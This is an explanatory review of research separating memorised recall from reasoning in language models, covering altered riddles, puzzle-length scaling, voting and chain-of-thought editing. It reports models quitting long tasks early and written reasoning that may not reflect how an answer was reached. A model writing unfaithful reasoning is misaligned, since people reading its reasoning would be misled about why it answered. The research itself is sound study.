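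A 2026 competition scored systems on both accuracy and independence from content. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes one entry, the organisers divided accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is the size of the content effect. An accuracy of 90 therefore gives a score of 90 when CE is 0 and about 53 when CE is 1.

### Riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) applied the method to recent models. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The explanation is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so the only explanation needed is that Monday follows Sunday.

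The study paired each of 30 riddles with a version in which a few words were changed to remove the trick. Nine models answered each of the 60 items ten times, which gave 5,400 responses. Each item came in a separate conversation, with a request for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the responses and classified each as "inventive" (looking for a trick) or "literal". A person checked 240 of them and largely agreed.

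For comparison, 100 adults each answered three real and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Real riddles completed nearly word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
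| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| **All models** | **84.9%** | **50.7%** | |
| **People** | **50.5%** | **80.5%** | |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles, and people did much better on them. Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, while people looked for one in only 11.6% of their answers to those riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally good at real riddles but 51 points apart on the altered ones.

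The comparison with people has some weaknesses. Each person saw both kinds of item in one sitting and could notice that some were straightforward, whereas a model saw only one item at a time. Fascendini and colleagues also excluded people's answers to riddles they already knew, but didn't do this for models. This removed only eight answers, so the real riddles were mostly new to the people, but they were often familiar to the models. The scores on real riddles therefore don't show whether people or models are better at solving unfamiliar riddles.

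The answer key isn't perfect either. Some items had more than one reasonable answer, so the figures above count as correct some answers that Fascendini and colleagues had not originally planned to accept. Models also did worse on altered riddles under the original, stricter key. But even under the revised key, only 25 December counts as the end of Christmas, although the season runs into January in some church calendars.

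### Testing for memorised riddles

The last column of the table comes from a test of whether models had memorised the real riddles. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue exactly as in the original. They chose 40% after a trial run in which 20% was often too little for the model to identify the riddle, and 60% left little to complete except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?"

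They scored each continuation with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the model's continuation has m and the original has n, the score is 2L/(m + n). They counted continuations that scored 0.8 or more as nearly word-for-word copies.

For one riddle, the prompt would be "A cowboy rode into town on Sunday, he", leaving 12 words for the model to complete. Suppose a model writes "three nights" instead of "one night" and ends with "How is that possible?" instead of "How is this possible?" Its continuation also has 12 words and shares nine with the original in order, so it scores 18/24, or 0.75. The model has plainly learned the riddle, but it misses the threshold because it learned another version. A low score therefore can't show that a riddle was absent from training. Qwen3.5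 produced close paraphrases of many riddles but only one near-exact continuation.

When a model's continuation was closer to the original, the model was more likely to solve the real riddle and less likely to solve the altered one. An increase of one standard deviation in closeness, measured by ROUGE-L, multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on real riddles and by 0.76 on altered ones. If a model had an 80% chance of solving a real riddle and a 50% chance of solving its altered version, that increase would change the chances to about 85% and 43%.

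Memorising a riddle is associated with doing worse on its altered version. This is better evidence that models rely on recall than the finding that models which memorised more riddles also solved more of them. Larger models may both memorise more and reason better, which would produce that correlation even if recall didn't help. But better reasoning should help with both versions of a riddle, so it wouldn't explain worse performance on the altered one.

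### Is the altered version harder, or unclear?

A model that fails an altered problem wasn't necessarily reciting, because the alteration may have made the problem harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 is arguably harder than base 10 because it has an extra digit, and that base 9 is arguably harder because its sums are longer on average. They also asked models to name a note in a famous melody transposed to another key. A model that remembers the melody in its usual key and then transposes it, as musicians often do, must carry out two steps instead of one.

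One way to answer this objection is to make the altered problem easier than the original. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) does this with 97 well-known puzzles. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

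The chameleons can't all become the same color. Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two groups and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two groups changes by 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to match, two groups must both reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of 3, but the differences here are 2, 2 and 4. Malek and colleagues changed 13 to 15, which makes the puzzle trivial because every purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

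They then rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles in new settings with the same logic, for example by turning the chameleons into football fans who change clubs. The new setting should help if the model had been misled by the resemblance to the original, but not if the trivial puzzle was hard in itself.

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
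| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models that Malek and colleagues tested did better in the new setting. The smallest gains were only three or four puzzles, but chance is unlikely to explain why all nine models improved. Resemblance to the original puzzles therefore caused some of the errors, but perhaps not all, because o1 still got 41% of the rewritten puzzles wrong. The models may have recognised some puzzles even in the new setting, or some questions may have been less obvious than intended. Testing people on the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

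Another objection is that a reader of a famous puzzle with one odd detail may reasonably assume it is a misprint. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found reasoning models openly making this assumption. One model was told that a pair of rabbits was "permanently infertile", but it interpreted this as temporarily infertile and solved the famous Fibonacci problem about breeding rabbits instead.

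Jang and colleagues tested the objection by adding hints that the problem contained no errors and that the model should follow it as written. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on altered problems from the AIME competition rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the hint, compared with 73% on the originals. Suspecting a misprint may therefore explain some of the failures, although the margins of error are around 7 points. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the remaining gap is due to altered problems being harder.

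Ambiguous wording needs a different control. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), two annotators repeatedly reworded the altered riddles and checked models' responses for valid interpretations the annotators had not intended. Testing people on the same riddles is a more independent check. People answered 80.5% of the altered riddles correctly, so most of them must have been clear enough.

People show content effects too, and we take this as evidence that belief influences their judgement, not that they can't reason. The same pattern in a model supports the same conclusion. But people made far fewer errors than the models on the altered riddles, so human error doesn't excuse the models' failures there.

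### Extended reasoning

Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the nine models used extended reasoning, so their results apply to models answering quickly. They explicitly turned it off only for Qwen3.5, whose long responses kept timing out, and used default settings for the others. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a retest with extended reasoning. That is an obvious next experiment, since a model that reasons for a few thousand tokens might well avoid errors such as overlooking that Monday follows Sunday.

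Earlier experiments give mixed evidence that extended reasoning would help. In Malek and colleagues' tests, reasoning models generally did better on trivial puzzles than other models, but the reasoning models were often newer and differed in other ways. Jang and colleagues made a closer comparison by turning extended reasoning on and off in the same model. Their 80 altered puzzles were based on ten ideas, so one badly chosen idea could affect the totals.

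| Model | Extended reasoning off | Extended reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |

The models usually noticed the change. A second model judged from the opening paragraphs of each response whether the first had understood the altered condition. By this measure, Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning understood the condition in 96% of attempts, but it gave the right answer in only 38% of those. When it understood the condition but answered wrongly, it seems to have reasoned its way back to the familiar problem.

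When Jang and colleagues forced Qwen3-32B to answer after 2,000 tokens of reasoning, its accuracy rose from 30% to 51% on altered AIME problems but fell from 73% to 29% on the originals. The models tested are from 2025, and later training may have changed this pattern. Still, the results suggest that more reasoning might not have helped the models in *The Riddle Riddle*.

### Mixtures of recall and reasoning

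A model may recite in some cases and reason in others, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the two lie on a continuum. In their experiment, models still did better than chance on most tasks under the changed conditions, and those that did well under the usual conditions generally did well under the changed ones too. On addition problems, showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between the two conditions but did not close it.

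A simple model shows what a partial drop can tell us. Suppose that in a fraction r of attempts the model recalls the famous answer, which is right for the original and wrong for the altered version. In the rest it works the problem out, with accuracy a on the original and b on the altered version. Then

accuracy on the original = r + (1 − r)a

accuracy on the altered version = (1 − r)b

If a and b are equal, r is the difference between the two scores. For the riddles, that gives r = 84.9% − 50.7%, or about 34%, and the models would be right 77% of the time when they worked the answer out. But a and b probably differ, since finding a trick is harder than doing without one. If we use people's scores for a and b, we get an r of 37% from the altered riddles and 69% from the real ones. Two scores can't determine three unknowns, so the size of a drop doesn't measure how much a model recites.

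The wrong answers can help show whether a model recited the old answer or applied the old kind of trick to new details. A model that says the cowboy's horse is called Monday has done the second. Fascendini and colleagues' category of inventive reasoning would include both, but Malek and colleagues looked more closely at the solutions. Of o1's 39 wrong answers to the 97 trivial puzzles, 22 reproduced the original puzzle's solution almost exactly, which is strong evidence of recitation in those cases.

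They also found recalled material in some correct answers. On the trivial chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes", but it got there by repeating the original puzzle's argument about multiples of 3 and finding that the argument no longer ruled out the outcome. It never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair off.

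## Experiments that make problems longer

A remembered answer is also little help when a problem gets bigger. Someone who has memorised the times tables up to 12 still needs a method to multiply 1,234 by 5,678. Researchers can therefore keep the rules of a task fixed, increase its size, and plot a model's accuracy against size. They can use the rules to generate as many new problems as they need, and check the answers with a short program.

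Longer problems offer more chances to make a mistake, so accuracy falls with length for almost any solver, including a person who knows exactly what to do. A drop in a model's accuracy as problems get longer could mean that the model has no general method, that it has one but sometimes makes mistakes when applying it, or that its answer exceeded the length limit.

### Multiplication with more digits

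*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks. The first was multiplying numbers of up to five digits. The second was a logic puzzle in which clues determine who lives in which house and with which pet. The third was choosing numbers from a list to make the largest possible sum without choosing two that are next to each other. For example, the best choice from the list 3, 5, 4 is 3 and 4. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time.

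Too little training on multiplication might explain this, so Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It then solved new problems almost perfectly when they were the same sizes as those in its training, but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on calculations with every step written out.

To locate the errors, the researchers drew each calculation as a graph, with arrows to each intermediate value from the values used to compute it. A wrong value can come from a faulty step, or from a correct step applied to values that were already wrong. Inherited errors usually outnumbered faulty steps, so the models did most single steps correctly. The models also reached some right answers despite errors in the calculation. When the trained model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size not included in its training, 82.3% of its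 correct answers had at least one error in the calculation.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match pieces of calculations they have seen before. As evidence, they found that the pieces needed for a problem had appeared in training more often when the model solved it than when it didn't. But pieces that are common in training may also be easier, for example because they contain smaller numbers, so this correlation doesn't establish that the models rely on matching.

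### Four puzzles and a collapse

Two years later, a group at Apple repeated the experiment with reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could set:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
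| Checkers Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one free square | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for N = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into given stacks | Roughly proportional to N |

The number of moves grows fastest in the Tower of Hanoi. To move N disks, a player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the N − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one.

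The models had to write out every move without tools, and a program checked the list. Most experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to the same model without it, and DeepSeek's R1 to V3, which doesn't have R1's training for reasoning. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

On small puzzles, the versions without extended reasoning did as well as or better than those with it, and used fewer tokens. Extended reasoning helped on medium puzzles. On large ones, every model's accuracy dropped to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks (31 moves), but most models had collapsed by nine disks (511 moves). John Pavlus contrasted this "complete accuracy collapse" with the Olympiad gold medals.

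Models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The decline was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the decline reflects a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales with difficulty.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The paper drew replies within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, pointed out that each move takes about 10 tokens to write. A 13-disk solution has 8,191 moves, so it needs about 82,000 tokens and exceeds the 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed sizes above 12 disks.

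The token limit can't explain the collapse, because an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and argues that models choose to stop early. In an informal replication, one model wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This could also explain the shorter chains of thought, if models give up when they expect the list of moves to be long and repetitive.

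But a model that only stopped early would produce a list of correct moves with the end missing. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first failure usually came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. Counting how many failed lists contain an illegal move and how many just end would show how much stopping early contributed to the failures.

Lawsen's other objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so a model that correctly answered that the puzzle was impossible scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues now report only smaller versions. But the models mostly fail from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle has a solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong on it after about four moves.

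An 11-move River Crossing puzzle was therefore harder for the model than a 31-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move, while River Crossing requires searching for a safe combination of passengers. Shojaee and colleagues add that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web. Either way, the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty across different puzzles.

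### Solving the puzzles with code

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they almost always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens. They may have recalled the program rather than worked out the method, because the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses.

*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) describes a more informative case, in which OpenAI's o4-mini, without tools, failed at River Crossing with five pairs and sometimes declared the puzzle impossible. With access to Python, it solved a version with twenty pairs and a boat for four. It simulated its first plan, detected that the plan failed and found another. GPT-4o, given the same tool, carried out a faulty plan without detecting the error. These are individual runs, so they show that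 o4-mini can do this, but not how often it does.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that a teacher who asks students to solve integrals by hand already knows the answers and wants to see whether they understand the method. The two sides are studying different systems. We should let a model use a computer if we want to know whether the two together can solve long puzzles, but we have to take the computer away to learn how long the model can keep its own steps in order. The second question still matters in practice because a model can't hand a long legal argument to a Python program.

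*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) compared the two systems on a task with no standard solution to recall. A random formula adds up terms such as a₃v₂v₇, where every letter is 0 or 1, and outputs whether the total is odd or even. The model is given the first g terms and a table of inputs and outputs, and has to find the next term. It needs both the table and the known terms, because it must cancel the effect of the known terms on each output.

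Without tools, accuracy collapsed as g increased, sooner in small models than in leading ones. When the models could write and run code, neither group showed the same collapse. The earlier terms in the prompt were always correct, so the models weren't building on their own errors. But a larger g also makes each step a longer calculation, because the model has more terms to cancel before it can find the next one.

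### The arithmetic of small errors

Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They took this as further evidence of a limit on reasoning. Their critics concluded instead that the models probably had trouble carrying out a plan, because being given one should have helped if they had lacked it.

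If a single mistake ruins the result and each move is independently right with probability p, the chance of getting all m moves right is p^m, the same arithmetic as for pass^k. This chance drops to one half at a length of ln(0.5)/ln(p) moves.

| Accuracy per move | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 13 disks (8,191 moves) | Length with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 69 moves |
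| 99.9% | 36% | 0.03% | 693 moves |
| 99.99% | 90% | 44% | 6,931 moves |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it makes the model reliable over tasks ten times as long. On a plot of Tower of Hanoi accuracy against the number of disks, the same improvement moves the point of collapse by only about three disks, because each added disk doubles the number of moves.

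These curves also drop steeply. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time solves puzzles with five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28% of the time and nine disks less than 1% of the time. A sudden drop on such a plot therefore doesn't mean that the model began to work differently at that size.

A constant error rate still doesn't fit the Apple results. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time, its accuracy would have been 99.83% per move. At that rate, it would have solved eight disks 66% of the time and nine disks 43%. Yet correct solutions almost disappeared from its chain of thought at eight disks. A constant rate would also put the first error at about the same move in every large puzzle, but the model got past move 100 with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. Its chance of a mistake on each move must have depended on the size of the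 puzzle.

Random choice of tokens doesn't cause the collapse either. Shojaee and colleagues reran R1 at temperature zero, which always picks the most probable token. It collapsed at eight disks, though it still solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with normal sampling.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) introduces a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without a chain of thought, was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. If its accuracy on each turn had stayed at 99%, falling below half would have taken 69 turns.

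To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of errors. When the history had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start. Golikov and colleagues also found that unrelated problems earlier in a prompt lowered accuracy. When the history had more errors, accuracy at turn 100 was lower still. Only the history differed, so the models' own mistakes make further mistakes more likely.

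The researchers suspect this comes from learning to predict text, since a passage with many errors is likely to continue with more. Larger models were no less affected, but reasoning models were unaffected and could also do far more steps in a single response. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, while R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

Whether a model can recover from a mistake matters as much as how often it makes one. Dziri and colleagues worked this out for a task that repeats the same operation. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step, c the highest chance that a step puts a wrong calculation right again, and s_n the chance of being right after n steps. The model is right after step n if it was right before and made no error, or was wrong before and recovered:

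s_n ≤ (1 − ε)s_(n−1) + c(1 − s_(n−1))

In the long run, accuracy s_n can't stay above c/(c + ε), where ε is the error rate and c is the recovery rate. If ε = 0.001, accuracy eventually falls to zero without recovery, but the long-run ceiling is 90% when c = 0.009.

Dziri and colleagues assume that c is very small because a model would recover only by luck, and so infer that transformers rapidly fail at long tasks. That assumption was reasonable for models that wrote each step once and never went back to it, but a reasoning model can check its earlier work, which may make c much larger than ε.

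*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Liao, 2026) presents a theorem that any single long chain of reasoning loses its direction exponentially fast. The theorem assumes that every step shrinks the difference between correct and incorrect reasoning by at least a fixed factor. Exponential decay follows directly from this assumption, so whether real models behave this way has to be tested separately.

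### A formula with two parameters

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain the fall in accuracy by noise in attention. In tasks such as adding long numbers, each step needs information from only a few earlier tokens. If the model gives slight weight to the irrelevant ones, the resulting errors build up as the text gets longer. Their model makes four assumptions:

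1. On a given task, the language model behaves like a small transformer whose parameters differ slightly from those of a perfect one.
2. This difference adds an error vector to the output, and the model writes a wrong token whenever the vector is longer than a threshold τ.
3. The largest error vector in an answer has q independent components, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v.
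4. The variance is v = σ²c², where c is now the length of the task. The typical error is then proportional to length, as it would be if the small errors all pushed in the same direction.

An answer is right if the squares of the q components add up to less than τ². With r = qσ²/τ², the probability of this is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here γ(s, x) is the integral of t^(s−1)e^(−t) from 0 to x, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The parameter r measures noise, and q is the number of directions in which the output could plausibly go wrong.

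For q = 2 the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares it, for r = 0.0001, with a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 50:

| Length c | Two-parameter formula | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 96% |
| 200 | 22% | 93% |
| 400 | 6% | 86% |

Accuracy stays near 100% while the errors are below the threshold, then drops quickly. This pattern is closer to the Tower of Hanoi results. If we keep q = 2 and choose r so that accuracy is 95% at 31 moves, the formula gives 4% at 255 moves and 1% at 511.

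For very long tasks, x = q/(2rc²) is close to 0, so the factor e^(−t) in the integral is close to 1 and γ(s, x) is approximately x^s/s. Since s = q/2, accuracy is roughly proportional to c^(−q). When q = 2, doubling the length c divides accuracy by about four. (The paper's main text gives the exponent as −2q, but the expansion in its appendix agrees with −q.) At large c, c^(−q) falls more slowly than p^c, the accuracy under a constant error rate, so the formula predicts a small chance of success at lengths where a constant error rate would leave almost none.

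Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were reversing a list, repeatedly multiplying and adding, the *Faith and Fate* task of choosing non-neighbouring numbers, the Tower of Hanoi, ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed method, binary addition, and multiplication by 7,869. They fitted r and q separately for each model and task. For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt gave an explicit rule for every move, and the model had to write the first c moves for ten disks. The fitted values imply a 50% chance of success at about 37 moves for R1, 70 for Flash and 130 for Pro.

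The formula fitted most of the data well but failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would violate the first assumption. When they told the model which method to use, the formula fitted the results. The formula also overestimated how well Flash reverses short lists.

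A good fit is weak evidence for the explanation behind the formula. If the small errors were independent, v would grow in proportion to c instead of c², and that version fits equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli prefer c² because it gives values of q that are easier to interpret. Even so, the best-fitting q for the same task, repeated multiplying and adding, was 13.9 for Flash and 1.0 for Pro. For Pro's addition by the prescribed method, it was 0.56, which can't be a number of directions.

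Changing the prompt gave more direct evidence. If a model loses track of which digit it should attend to, labeling the digits should help. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that the digit in the hundreds place becomes the coefficient of x². The noise parameter for multiplication fell from 0.022 to 0.004, and Flash did better than Pro with the ordinary prompt. But the new prompt also changed the method of multiplication, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

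### One move at a time

In the original puzzles, a model had to remember where every disk was while it wrote the list of moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, October 2025) removed that requirement by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time through a program that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position.

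Accuracy still collapsed, and at fewer disks than when the same models wrote the whole list of moves at once. The models looped back to earlier positions and often repeated the moves they had made there. Neither the length of the answer nor the need to remember the position can explain these failures.

Several features of the experiment limit what it can show. The prompt included every earlier move, so a bad start could affect later moves, as it did in the running-total task. The two models played without extended reasoning, and Su and colleagues ran each condition only once. They suggest that writing the whole list at once may have let the models recall a memorised solution.

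A month later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) described a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The system used a separate call to a language model for each step and took several votes on every move. Because no call saw the whole history, earlier mistakes couldn't lead to later ones as they had in Su and colleagues' work.

We can work out why voting helps so much. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that all the wrong votes agree, and that voting continues until one answer leads by k votes. If the votes are independent, the right answer wins with probability

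1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the chance of a million moves without an error is 99.9%. With a single vote per move, a perfect run of that length would be practically impossible. But if p is below one half, voting makes errors more likely. At p = 0.4, the right answer wins only 23% of the time, and more votes reduce this towards zero.

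*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the solution method for two puzzles and asked for each move in isolation, showing only the current position. With up to 12 disks in the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move, low enough for voting to correct. In Checkers Jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but with 12 or more checkers on each side, o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time, too often for majority voting to correct. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with 15 on each side. The hard moves differed between models, so the difficulty doesn't come from the puzzle alone.

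Considering each move in isolation stops mistakes from spreading, but it also prevents the model from noticing them. Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by letting the model look ahead. When the model gives conflicting answers for the next move, their system asks it to write eight moves in a row, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The system discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote on the next move. A wrong move may lead to an obvious problem a few moves later, which gives the model a reason to revise it. With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles with up to 13 checkers on each side (195 moves), compared with 11 (143 moves) when it considered each move separately.

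Context can therefore help as well as harm. Getting the first move right made GPT-5.2 much more reliable on the rest of an eight-move sequence. It could often make a hard move after easier ones, but failed when the same move came first. On large puzzles, it did better when it wrote as many moves as it could before starting afresh than when it made each move separately.

### What an accuracy curve can decide

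Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the method to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size. They proposed that accuracy should fall gradually if a model has a real method for solving the puzzles and abruptly if it relies on rules of thumb, and they concluded that the models rely on rules of thumb.

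The shape of the curve can't support that conclusion, because if a model followed the right method with 99% accuracy per move, its accuracy would also drop abruptly when each added disk doubles the number of moves. Utsho and colleagues mention this effect. They define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls most steeply, and every falling curve has such a point.

A curve can rule out a constant, independent error rate, as the Tower of Hanoi results did. To choose between the other explanations, researchers need to look at the individual errors or change the conditions:

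| Possible cause of the fall | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The answer is too long | Failed answers stop early without a wrong step, and a higher limit moves the collapse |
| Earlier mistakes cause later ones | Accuracy recovers when someone corrects the history |
| A few steps are hard | Errors occur at the same steps in every run, and voting doesn't remove them |
| The model doesn't know the method | Accuracy recovers when the prompt explains the method |

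By these tests, earlier mistakes explain part of the fall in the running-total task, hard steps explain much of the failure in Checkers Jumping, and not knowing the method is unlikely to explain the Tower of Hanoi results. The same model can also fail for more than one reason.

The problem lengths that models can handle go out of date quickly. GPT-5 could carry out about twenty times as many steps of the running-total task as R1, which DeepSeek had released earlier the same year. The newest models in these experiments, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, are older than the models behind the proofs of autumn 2026. Today's models may well solve much longer puzzles without tools, but we can't work out how much longer by extending the old curves.

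## Experiments that edit the chain of thought

Researchers can also keep the problem fixed and edit the model's written reasoning. Suppose a model writes "14 × 3 = 42" on the way to an answer, and someone changes the 42 to 52 before the model continues. If the final answer changes, that answer depends on the edited step. In theory, some problems require written steps, but a model may reach an answer first and then write a plausible derivation of it.

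People who read a chain of thought to learn why a model gave an answer assume that the text accurately reflects how the model reached it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and estimated that 21.7% rely on the text as an account of how the model works. The paper calls such an account faithful if it identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors led to the answer. No single experiment tests all of this. Editing the steps tests whether the text influences the answer, and planting a hint in the question tests whether the text omits a factor that influenced the answer.

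### Necessary and sufficient steps

A step in a chain of thought is necessary if deleting it changes the model's answer, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer with that step alone as with the full chain. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measured both properties for 16 models. In one example, GPT-5.4 wrote five steps to conclude that the film review "very, very slow" is negative. It reached the same verdict whichever step was deleted, and whichever step it was given alone, so all five steps were sufficient and none was necessary.

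A chain can matter even if no single sentence in it is necessary. If two sentences state the same intermediate result, deleting either one does not change the answer, but deleting both might. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 55 percentage points on school mathematics by writing steps, yet deleting one sentence changed its answer only 3.6% of the time.

Basu and Chakraborty found the strongest dependence in OpenAI's o4-mini and concluded that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their reasoning steps. On film reviews, o4-mini's answer changed after 88.3% of deletions, and a single sentence alone recovered the original answer only 1.6% of the time. But a review is either positive or negative, so a model that guessed would recover the answer about half the time. The 1.6% rate suggests that o4-mini often gave no readable answer to the edited text. If so, the 88.3% figure may also be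 an artefact.

Deleting a sentence also leaves a gap that the model would not have left. Resampling avoids this. The experimenter goes back to just before a sentence, has the model write a different one and continue to an answer, and repeats this many times. If 90 of 100 continuations reach a certain answer with the original sentence, and only 50 of 100 do with other sentences, the original raised the chance of that answer by 40 percentage points. Paul Bogdan and colleagues used 100 continuations in *Thought Anchors* (2025) and identified sentences that make a plan or go back on an earlier step as influential.

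### Cutting and corrupting the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced several of the standard edits. An Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters answered questions from eight multiple-choice tests, writing about four sentences of reasoning each time. The researchers then made four kinds of change:

1. They cut the text after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer at once.
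2. They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.
3. They replaced the whole text with dots.
4. They had another model reword the beginning of the text, then let the first model continue.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find what share of the population owns at least four. The model had correctly calculated 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

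| Test | Accuracy without and with written steps | Answers changed by cutting the text | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28%, 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42%, 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71%, 66% | 12% | 23% |
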